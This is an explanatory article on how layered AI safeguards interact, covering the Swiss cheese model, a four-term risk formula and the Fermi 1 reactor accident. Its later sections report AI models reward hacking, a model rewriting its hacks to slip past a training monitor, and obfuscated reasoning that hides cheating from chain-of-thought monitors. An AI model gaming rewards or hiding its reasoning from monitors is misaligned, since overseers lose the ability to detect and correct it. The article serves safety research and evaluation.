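# How AI safeguard layers can weaken one another

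## What the Swiss cheese picture assumes about AI safeguards

A safeguard layer is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system even if other measures fail. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, put several such layers around each model because no single layer works every time. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and it has long been standard in nuclear power. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model, a drawing that the psychologist James Reason developed to explain industrial accidents. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when there is a path through all the slices.

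The Swiss cheese picture shows why several imperfect layers can be safer than one good one. People also multiply the layers' failure rates to get a very small overall failure rate. This calculation relies on two assumptions, and AI safeguards can violate both.

### One request and one agent in the stack

A developer starts with a base model, a network trained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it further to refuse dangerous requests and behave acceptably at work. This safety training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a high score more likely. Safety training changes the model itself, while the other common layers operate outside it.

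A user who wants instructions for a chemical weapon might wrap the request in a story about a chemist. An input classifier, a model that labels text as acceptable or harmful, checks the message first and can block it. It can use only the user's message, since no answer exists yet. If the classifier lets the message through, it goes to the main model, whose safety training may produce a refusal. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, reads this reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a passage that identifies the story as a pretext and then plans the synthesis anyway. An output classifier labels the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing, and can cut it off. Finally, human reviewers check a small share of the traffic, mostly what the automatic layers flagged,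 and often only after the user has the answer. They can close the account and have the faulty layer fixed.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that any program would pass. The input classifier has nothing to catch, because the request is ordinary and the engineer is honest. The output classifier is built to spot content such as weapons recipes, and this code looks harmless. Safety training should have made the cheating less likely, but in this case it failed. The chain-of-thought monitor can still catch the cheating if the agent wrote its plan down, and the human who approves the change can catch it if they open the test files. At most three of the five layers therefore protect against this hazard, and possibly only the human reviewer does.

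Safeguards vary by developer. Some also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agents can access.

### Reason's slices and holes

Reason first studied the psychology of everyday slips. He turned to organisations after a run of disasters in the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Challenger* shuttle. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, observed that most of these systems had elaborate safety devices, and that each disaster needed several causes together, all necessary and none sufficient alone. He drew the parts of an organisation as planes one behind another, and wrote of a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences.

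John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, had the idea for the planes. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) report in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model and its critics, that he and Reason sketched the first version on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, later contributed the comparison to cheese. The image took its familiar form in Reason's book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) and reached a far wider public through his three-page article for doctors, *Human error* (Reason, 2000).

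The holes have two origins. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect on a defence is usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and maintainers leave in the system, and they can lie dormant for years. An AI stack has both kinds. Approving a change without reading it is an active failure by the reviewer. Training a classifier almost entirely on English creates a latent condition, which may go unnoticed until somebody writes in Swahili.

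Reason wrote in 2000 that the holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", and that an accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment. He attributed this movement to operators' errors and to decisions higher up. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) singled out an organisation's culture as the only influence widespread enough to affect every layer at once.

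Reason also warned in 1990 that elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it. In 1998 he called such defences "a mixed blessing", because operators who are remote from the hazard and rarely see anything go wrong can easily stop being afraid. His 1997 book has a chapter called "Dangerous defences". The 1990 paper's working assumptions include that more complex systems contain more latent failures, but that simpler systems need fewer of them for an accident because they have fewer defences. Reason's texts therefore contain the idea that protection can undermine protection, but his well-known Swiss cheese drawing leaves it out.

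### The multiplication

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmful requests past two classifiers, each of which misses 10%. The first lets 100 through. The second catches 90 of those, and 10 get past both. Leakage, the number or share of harmful cases that get past the layers in question, drops from 10% to 1%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) extend the same calculation. They compare one safety technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. This is attractive because nobody knows how to build a single technique that reliable, while ten mediocre ones sound achievable.

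The exact rule for two layers is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

This rule always holds, but it gives 1% only if someone uses 10% as the last factor, which is the second classifier's miss rate across all harmful requests.

Filling it in that way assumes that the failures are independent, so that a miss by the first classifier doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. But the 100 of 1,000 requests that got through are the ones that are well disguised or in a rare language, and the same features may well fool the second classifier too. If it misses every one of them, leakage stays at 10% and the second classifier adds no protection. In Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques, perfect correlation puts the chance of harm back at one in ten, which is ten times worse than with the single technique they started from.

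The other assumption, which is easier to overlook because it does not appear in the formula, is that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. A developer who measures each classifier separately may find that each misses 10% of harmful cases, then multiply those figures to estimate how much a system with both will miss. But if adding the second classifier causes the first to miss 20%, 10% is the wrong number to multiply, even if the failures are independent. A correct calculation must also account for overlapping failures, layers that perform worse alongside others, changes in the stream of harmful cases, and any new route to harm that the added layer opens.

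### How the picture entered AI safety

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the science, uses a Swiss cheese diagram to explain why developers layer their safeguards. Its caption says multiple layers can compensate for flaws in individual ones, and the text gives the standard reason that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. This is a careful claim, since it covers only a reduced chance of harm and doesn't quantify the reduction.

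Developers argue in similar terms. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles for safety and alignment, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing deliberate misuse in its technical safety plan. They also cite Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who sees his field (the study of what goes on inside a model) as one layer among several. Dung and Mai see this as a change of outlook. AI safety researchers used to look for a single technique dependable enough to solve the alignment problem on its own, and many have now given up on finding one.

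Layered AI safeguards are often compared to measures against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut infections although none of them works perfectly. The comparison illustrates the benefit of layering well, but these measures barely affect one another, since a mask doesn't change how well a vaccine works.

Dung and Mai's paper is about the independence assumption, and tentatively concludes that many of the techniques it examines share ways of failing. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, warns against treating defence in depth as simple duplication, and says safeguards should draw on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat them all. The survey also calls for explicit connections between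 safeguards, which the Swiss cheese picture leaves out. For example, an alarm at one stage has to trigger whoever has authority at another stage, and quickly enough to matter.

Dung and Mai say less about the second assumption. They ask whether techniques are compatible, and note that some fit easily into today's training methods while others require a different way of building the model. That covers techniques that are hard to combine. The more awkward case is when two layers combine easily and everything appears to run, but one of them now works less well.

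### The dispute over the model

Safety scientists have argued about Reason's drawing for two decades, and Larouzee and Le Coze set out the main criticisms. Erik Hollnagel classes it as "complex linear" because latent conditions and unsafe acts add up along a line, whereas causes and effects in a real organisation act on one another. Sidney Dekker objects to the idea that a system can be divided into independent parts. He fears that practitioners who accept it will perfect each component and neglect the whole. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the harshest critic. She says the model repeats a 1930s theory of accidents as rows of falling dominoes and takes the independence of barriers for granted. Analysts in her school, whose methods include one called STPA, look for unsafe control actions and faulty feedback as well as broken parts.

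The domino criticism is wrong. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, while a hole in the first slice normally leads only as far as the second slice. He writes that the chance of every barrier failing together is tiny if the barriers are independent, but grants in a footnote that they often are not, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He does not count this against the model.

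Whether he is right depends on what the Swiss cheese model is used for. Hopkins holds that preventing accidents requires only learning how past ones could have been stopped, not predicting the future. That seems fair for an investigator working backwards from an accident. Every barrier has already failed, and the drawing helps the investigator ask why each one did, including whether they failed for a common reason. But a developer who shows the same drawing before releasing an AI model is predicting that the safeguards will work, and that prediction rests mostly on the layers being independent.

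In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, which Reason wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Paries, he conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese picture and said it was never meant as that sort of scientific model. Larouzee and Le Coze similarly defend it as a shared image that lets people from different trades talk about the same system. They also complain that critics attacked only the 2000 version, although Reason had drawn others. One from 1993 has an arrow running from management decisions straight to the barriers, and one from 1995 has double-headed arrows for feedback. This defends Reason better than it defends the picture in circulation, since Larouzee and Le Coze themselves say the 1995 version was quickly abandoned. They also suggest that some critics had rival methods to sell, which may be true but does not answer the objections.

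Even as a shared image, the Swiss cheese model has limits. Larouzee and Le Coze describe Thomas Perneger's 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident. Most agreed that closing a hole makes a system safer, but few said the same of adding a barrier, which is the lesson AI developers draw from the model. Doctors have since proposed replacements, including *Hot cheese*, which starts from the complaint that Reason's picture of complex systems is too simple and static.

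### Aligned holes and altered holes

The complaint that the picture is static needs qualifying, because the picture can represent quite a lot. The holes in each slice can stand for the harmful cases that layer misses, so a case gets through the stack only if every layer misses it. If two layers each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and it is 1% if their misses are independent. The picture can show this overlap by putting holes in the same place on both slices. It can also show a common cause that makes holes in several slices, as Reason did with culture, and, with a little imagination, holes that drift over time.

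In all these versions, an extra layer is at worst useless. It can block some or none of the remaining paths, but it cannot open a new one, because adding a set to an intersection never makes the intersection larger.

That guarantee no longer holds once the holes in one slice depend on which other slices are present. For example, a developer with a working chain-of-thought monitor might add safety training that penalises the model whenever the monitor flags it. This training is a new slice, and it may well stop some bad behaviour. But it can also teach the model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, so that the unchanged monitor misses cases it used to catch.

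## When adding a layer makes the whole less safe

Penalising a model for whatever its monitor flags makes the system safer only if the training prevents more harm than it hides from the monitor. Multiplying failure rates doesn't help a developer determine whether it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

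### The four terms

Suppose layer A works alone and misses a share *a* of the harmful cases. The developer then adds layer B, which misses a share *b* when tested by itself. Simple multiplication puts the new risk at *a* × *b*. A fuller account is:

risk with both layers = *m* × *a′* × *b*(given A fails) + *n*

- *m* is changed demand: the number of harmful cases the layers face once B is there, divided by the number before. It is 1 if nothing changes, and 1.2 if there are a fifth more.
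- *a′* is A's miss rate with B in place. If it is higher than *a*, B has degraded A.
- *b*(given A fails) is the share of A's misses that B misses too. It captures dependence, and it equals *b* if the two layers fail independently.
- *n* is the new failure path: harm that happens only because B is there, as a share of the original number of harmful cases.

Adding B does harm when this total exceeds *a*. The formula doesn't include B's own miss rate *b*, which is the figure a developer is most likely to have.

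The term *m* reflects only the number of harmful cases, not their kind. If B changes the mix of harmful cases, this affects the two miss rates, which have to be measured on the new mix. The terms can also change in the developer's favour. A visible filter may deter some attackers, which brings *m* below 1, and B's alerts may help engineers repair A, which brings *a′* below *a*.

### A worked example

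In an example with illustrative numbers, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a month, mostly because outsiders have tricked it. Layer A, a monitor, checks each action before it runs and misses 100 of the harmful ones, so *a* = 0.1. The company adds layer B, a second monitor that checks the actions A let through and can undo them. Tested alone, B also misses 10% of harmful actions.

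| Effect included | *m* | *a′* | *b*(given A fails) | *n* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple multiplication) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dependence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Degradation | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Changed demand | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| New failure path | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

An action disguised well enough to fool monitor A often fools monitor B as well, so B catches only half of A's misses. As a result, 50 harmful actions a month get past both monitors, rather than the 10 the company expects.

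Two full checks also make the agent too slow. To save time, the company cuts how much of the agent's history A reads, and A now misses 150 harmful actions instead of 100. B stops half of those, leaving 75. Reassured by the second monitor, the company also lets the agent read email from outside, which brings a fifth more attacks. A misses 180 of the resulting 1,200 harmful actions, and B misses 90 of those 180.

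Finally, B occasionally mistakes a security fix for an attack and reverses it, and an intruder gets in through the reopened gap. Twenty such cases a month bring the total to 110, 10 more than when A worked alone.

The company would have trouble noticing that adding monitor B made the system less safe, because its records show B stopping 90 harmful actions a month. Many of those actions reached B only because installing it had weakened A and led the company to expose the agent to more attacks.

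### Why dependence differs from the other terms

If dependence is the only problem, at worst B fails whenever A does and adds nothing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) work out the gain from adding B, which in the notation used here is *a* × (1 − *b*(given A fails)) and is never negative. But degradation, changed demand and new failure paths can each turn that gain into a loss.

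The 0.5 in the example is realistic. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had several language models judge 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two of the judges missed 59 each, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 6 actions would have got past both, but 29 did. The second judge therefore missed about half of what the first had missed, though adding it still cut leakage from 10.5% to 5.2%. A judge paired with text-matching rules did much better, with 7 actions getting past both, compared with about 8 expected if their errors were independent. Yang collected each layer's verdicts separately on the same fixed actions, so the experiment measures dependence and could not have detected the other three effects.

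Dependence still affects whether B does harm, because it determines how large the other effects can be before they outweigh B's benefit. With no new failure path, B breaks even when the flow of harmful cases past A, *m* × *a′*, has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ *b*(given A fails). If B catches 90% of A's misses, that flow has to grow tenfold before B does harm. If B catches half, the flow has to double, and if B catches a tenth, it has to grow by only about 11%.

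Failures from a new path subtract directly from whatever gain is left. Before the last step of the example, B was preventing 10 cases in 1,000, so any *n* above 0.01 would have made it harmful.

### Stacks tested whole

The other three effects show up only when someone tests the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out harmful answers, first against each safeguard alone and then against the stack. One safeguard, a guard classifier, blocked nearly everything, so they also tested the stack without it.

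When tested separately, those six safeguards all failed on the same 47% of harmful requests. Combined, they failed on 57%. The best of the six alone failed on 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. The pairs did slightly worse, but the differences were too small to be meaningful. Because the search tailored its prompts to each arrangement, the shortfall also includes whatever an attacker gains by adapting, and the experiment can't show how much of it is degradation.

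The results for harmless requests are easier to interpret. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that every safeguard let through on its own. Overlapping holes can't explain those 23 refusals. One safeguard adds an instruction that primes the model to refuse, and another scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. Refusing harmless requests makes a system less useful rather than dangerous, but these refusals show how one layer can change the input another receives.

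Degradation can also come from a plain engineering mistake. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in an AI agent's memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one defence lost access to the stored memories and crashed on every question. The crashes alerted them to the fault, and they fixed it before the runs they report. They add that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result, which seems more worrying for anyone running such a stack in a real product.

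### The Fermi 1 accident

The clearest example of a new failure path comes from Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor near Newport, Michigan, that used liquid sodium as its coolant. The sodium entered at the bottom of the vessel, where a steel cone helped direct it up through the core. The cone was also meant to spread out falling fuel if the core melted, because fuel that collected in one place might restart the chain reaction.

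Late in the project, engineers screwed six thin zirconium plates onto the cone, because zirconium withstands more heat than steel. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes the plates as a safety upgrade for an accident in which all coolant flow through the core stopped.

Two of the plates came loose, and the sodium carried them upward. On October 5, 1966, as the operators were raising power, two fuel assemblies overheated, and nearly 40% of one and about 25% of the other melted. The plates were meant to limit the damage from a meltdown, but one had caused this meltdown by blocking the flow of coolant through the assemblies. Later calculations and experiments indicated that it had blocked about 97% of the flow.

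The engineers took a long time to establish this. The reactor's project staff identified the first loose plate, about a millimetre thick, only in January 1968. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reported tests that reasonably confirmed it could have blocked enough sodium to melt the fuel. An inspection found the second plate that November. Costello (1969), in a later issue of the same series, thought this plate was more likely to have caused the blockage because it had a broader flat surface.

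There had been warnings in June 1966, when the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than it should have been, and in August, when it was 40 to 47% hotter. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved some fuel around to check. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, blames them for continuing to run the reactor, but he also traces the accident back to the design review, where asking what would happen if a plate broke loose could have prevented it.

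In the formula, the plates offered almost no benefit to offset *n*. They were meant to guard against a total loss of coolant flow, which engineers later concluded was impossible. Even a tiny chance of a plate coming loose therefore made the reactor less safe. The Swiss cheese drawing can't show this, because the harm came from the slice itself rather than its holes.

The plant's other layers worked. Radiation monitors raised the alarm, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. *Fermi*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the site's history, reports that there was no abnormal release to the environment and that the reactor restarted three years and nine months later.

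### Side effects of other nuclear safeguards

Nichols and Wildavsky (1987), in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that Fermi-style side effects are common in nuclear plants, with examples of all three harmful terms. Insulation that protects workers from hot pipes is an example of degradation, because it also hides cracks from inspectors. Shutting down a reactor at the first sign of trouble changes demand, because sudden changes of temperature and pressure then strain the equipment more often. Restraints that stop a broken pipe from whipping about add a new failure path, because they can make the piping bind when nothing is broken.

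An inspector said that the number of devices for damping pipe vibration had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Each device can fail, and workers have to remove it for inspection and then reinstall it.

They conclude that piling on safety measures is "not often" an effective way to improve safety. Their evidence doesn't establish this. They show convincingly that the devices have harmful side effects, but not that the total harm outweighs what the devices prevent. They give no failure rates with and without the devices, and they say themselves that no one knows how safe the plants are.

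### Why most added layers still help

After the accident, Fermi's owners fitted guards at the inlets of the fuel assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core, so that a loose object could not block the flow in the same way. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that the guards were "an improvement in plant safety". The engineers were right to respond with more safeguards, because the accident was an argument against those particular plates rather than against layers in general.

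The break-even arithmetic also favours a strong layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard classifier cut the attack's success from 74% to 3%, so it missed only about 4% of what got past the model's own training. Even if adding the classifier had stopped the model from refusing anything, the attack would have succeeded about 4% of the time, assuming the classifier still caught the same share. Weakening the model's own refusals therefore could not have made the classifier harmful without a large new failure path or an enormous rise in attacks.

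A small side effect is enough to cancel the benefit of a layer that catches little of what the existing layers miss, so these are the layers to worry about. Testing a layer alone is a poor way to identify them. When Yang added rules about cloud services to the text-matching layer, its miss rate when used alone fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of what a stack of three judges had missed than it did before. Dung and Mai similarly argue that, in setting research priorities, a technique that fails more often can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails in different cases. For example, adding an independent layer that misses 30% of all cases is better than adding one that misses 10% of all cases but half of those the existing layer misses.

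### What a developer has to measure

To know whether B helps, a developer needs to know *a* before B was added and all four terms afterwards. Two of those four can come from ordinary testing. The developer can measure *a* and *a′* by running A on the same harmful cases with B off and then on, and can estimate the dependence term by running B on the cases A missed. The dependence estimate rests on few cases, and the better A is, the fewer there are. Yang began with 560 actions but had only 59 misses by one judge on which to check the other.

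The developer also has to decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Switching between the two definitions reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether the company actually has someone to handle the referrals.

A developer can't measure *m* with a fixed set of test cases, because whoever built the set has already decided how many harmful cases it contains. To estimate *m*, the developer has to compare real use before and after B is added, allowing for whatever else changed in the meantime. Tests made up only of harmful cases will usually miss *n* as well. Fermi's plates came loose during ordinary running, when there was no emergency, and the second monitor in the example did damage by reversing legitimate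 repairs. To find that kind of harm, the developer also has to run B on everyday work and look for damage that would not have happened without it.

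## Monitors that lose their value when used in training

Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour can raise the monitor's miss rate from a few per cent to nearly 100%. Developers with a working monitor will be tempted to do this because it looks like an easy way to reduce the bad behaviour the monitor already detects.

### Five cheats that still pay

Suppose a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks during training and cheats in 100 of them, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the task asks. Earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring like this is called reward hacking. A chain-of-thought monitor flags 95 of the cheats and misses 5, which is a very good result.

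The developer now gives every flagged attempt a score of zero, so reinforcement learning eliminates the kinds of cheating that the monitor flags. The other 5 cheats still get full marks, because the scoring code can't distinguish them from honest successes. An unflagged cheat may even score better than an honest attempt, which averages only half a mark if it succeeds half the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever those 5 attempts had in common. After many rounds, the model might cheat in 60 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor might flag none of those 60.

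The penalty reduced cheating from 100 to 60 per 1,000 attempts. But the chance that an unflagged attempt is a cheat has risen from about 0.6% (5 out of 905) to 6%. If the monitor also blocks whatever it flags once the model is in use, 60 cheats per 1,000 attempts now get through, up from 5. In the formula, *m* has improved from 1 to 0.6, but the monitor's miss rate has risen from 0.05 to 1, and the penalty can't make up for that because it works only during training.

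The developer sees the flags drop from 95 to zero. A model that had stopped cheating altogether would produce exactly the same record.

This only requires a score that counts unflagged cheats as successes and enough training rounds for their advantage over flagged cheats to add up. The model doesn't need to know about the monitor or intend to deceive.

A test in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, suggests how repeated feedback can weaken a monitor. The testers took records of reward hacks that Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. With a single try, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. With up to 50 edits, and the monitor's comments available between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below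 that threshold. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. That seems right, but a developer who did train against it would also be giving the model many attempts and feedback on each.

### Why the reasoning is informative in the first place

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. Training normally scores only the answer, so the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. Older chatbots also produced reasoning when a user asked them to think step by step, but training pushed that reasoning, like the rest of their output, to seem helpful and harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the newer kind of reasoning as a private space where training does not punish the model for what it writes.

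This is why a model's reasoning can contain a plan that its answer would never mention. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a scoring flaw, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Drawing on experiments by Baker and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues warn that supervising the reasoning directly can make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. The outcome in the invented example is what researchers call obfuscated reward hacking, in which the model continues to reward hack but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

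How much value a monitor can lose in training depends on why the model writes out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece, information passes in one direction through a fixed stack of processing steps. A late result can get back to an early step only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a chain of thinking longer than the stack has to pass through the text. Propensity applies to easier tasks, where the model could do the work internally but tends to write it out anyway.

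A monitor that relies on habit is less secure, because training can change a habit without making the model any better at silent thinking. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a critique by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, argues that training on the chain of thought probably affects mostly such habits. If so, warnings about misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as a simple cheat on a test, would disappear first, while a long, intricate sabotage plan would still have to appear somewhere in the text.

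That is somewhat reassuring, but Korbak and colleagues give two caveats. A model might write down only the innocent-looking part of its reasoning on a hard problem and work out the incriminating part internally. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require hard reasoning at all, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

Anthropic makes a similarly modest claim for Mythos Preview. It argues only that if a topic is missing from the model's written reasoning, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. Anthropic does not trust the written reasoning to be complete, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. One piece of evidence for the claim is that paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not hurt its performance in mathematics, so the words seem to carry their ordinary meaning. However, the model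 does benefit slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so some useful computation can happen behind unrelated text.

### Pressure that nobody intended

Keeping the monitor out of the training score does not fully protect it. Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect pressures, the simplest of which comes from shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Largely the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so penalising answers that mention something can also make the model less likely to mention it in its reasoning.

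*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), reports this effect in toy experiments. Penalising a property of the output also removed it from the reasoning, even when it mattered for the task. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind welcomed the work but pointed out that it tested only one task and that the cheat was easy, probably needing little or no reasoning. The experiments therefore show that spillover can remove reasoning a model hardly needed, but leave open whether it can remove reasoning a model depends on.

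Human ratings can also shape a model's reasoning, though less directly. If people comparing two answers can read the reasoning behind each, ugly reasoning may put them off a good answer. Developers then use those ratings to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences and is used to score new answers. The reward model is never given the reasoning, but its scores still reflect a preference that the reasoning helped to form. Publishing the reasoning can have a similar effect. Users could spot and report problems, but embarrassing passages would also give the company a legal and reputational motive to clean the reasoning up. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend either publishing the reasoning or withholding it.

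In the third route, engineers use the monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks, without penalising the model. The flaws that remain are those the model exploits without being detected, and the next model trains on tasks that contain only those flaws. Over several generations, this selects for undetected cheating much as a penalty would.

Patching flaws should select for hidden cheating less strongly than penalizing flagged attempts does, however. A penalty removes the reward only from attempts that the monitor flagged, while a patch removes it from every attempt that exploits the flaw, including those whose reasoning looked clean. If the 5 unflagged cheats in the example used the same flaws as the other 95, fixing those flaws would end all 100. Patching selects for hidden cheating only to the extent that hidden cheats rely on flaws that flagged cheats don't use. Anthropic patches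 flaws that its monitors find, after looking for the root cause, and keeps its outermost monitors out of both the training and the testing of fixes.

A model can also pick up concealment from an older one. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This chain went back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ordinary training settings may also affect what a model reveals in its reasoning. In a small study at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that reward hacking showed up in the reasoning of a model trained without a standard penalty for drifting from its starting point, but not in the reasoning of a model trained with it.

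### Anthropic's accidental grading

The obvious precaution is to hide the chain of thought from whatever assigns the score. Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the reasoning. Both companies discovered that they had accidentally broken this rule.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error was limited to office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the scoring code included models that predict human preferences, so training put some pressure on the model to produce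 reasoning that people would like. Anthropic said it did not know whether this had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research lists two earlier lapses. One exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and the other, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid the practice. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have revealed the larger error. At a rate of 8%, a sample of 100 has a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one exposed case, but at 0.01% the chance is about 1%. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic check that alters only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and looks for a change in the score.

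They also say that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on reading the reasoning, and that the company is probably more careful with the parts it does rely on.

Anthropic disclosed more cases in its August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its new estimates of the share of episodes with exposed reasoning that went into training: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos Preview figure is down from 8% in April, possibly because it counts only episodes later used in training. But the list of affected models is longer, and Anthropic admits in the report that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic regards the 2.7% as a lower bound and is introducing controls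 meant to bring the rate below 0.1%.

According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, though it sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful. The evidence for damage comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In April, Anthropic reported that the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The increase is worrying, but it is hard to attribute to the leaks alone because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor.

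### What OpenAI's evidence can and can't rule out

Redwood Research contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically, ran it over past training, and found some of its own. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of an attempt).

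OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research, which saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis before publication, mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the grader access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to its scores, and that the models' results on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stretch of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the same test results.

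The reviewer says this removes about 80% of the extra concern that the news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for these methods to find.

A grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when OpenAI worded their instructions slightly differently. But two such graders might easily disagree 3% of the time, which would make a 1% shift caused by the reasoning hard to detect. Even a shift that small could affect a large amount of training. If GPT-5.4 Thinking was trained on ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is the reviewer's guess, then 1% of 1.5% of that is still 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that this is more than in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability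 declines.

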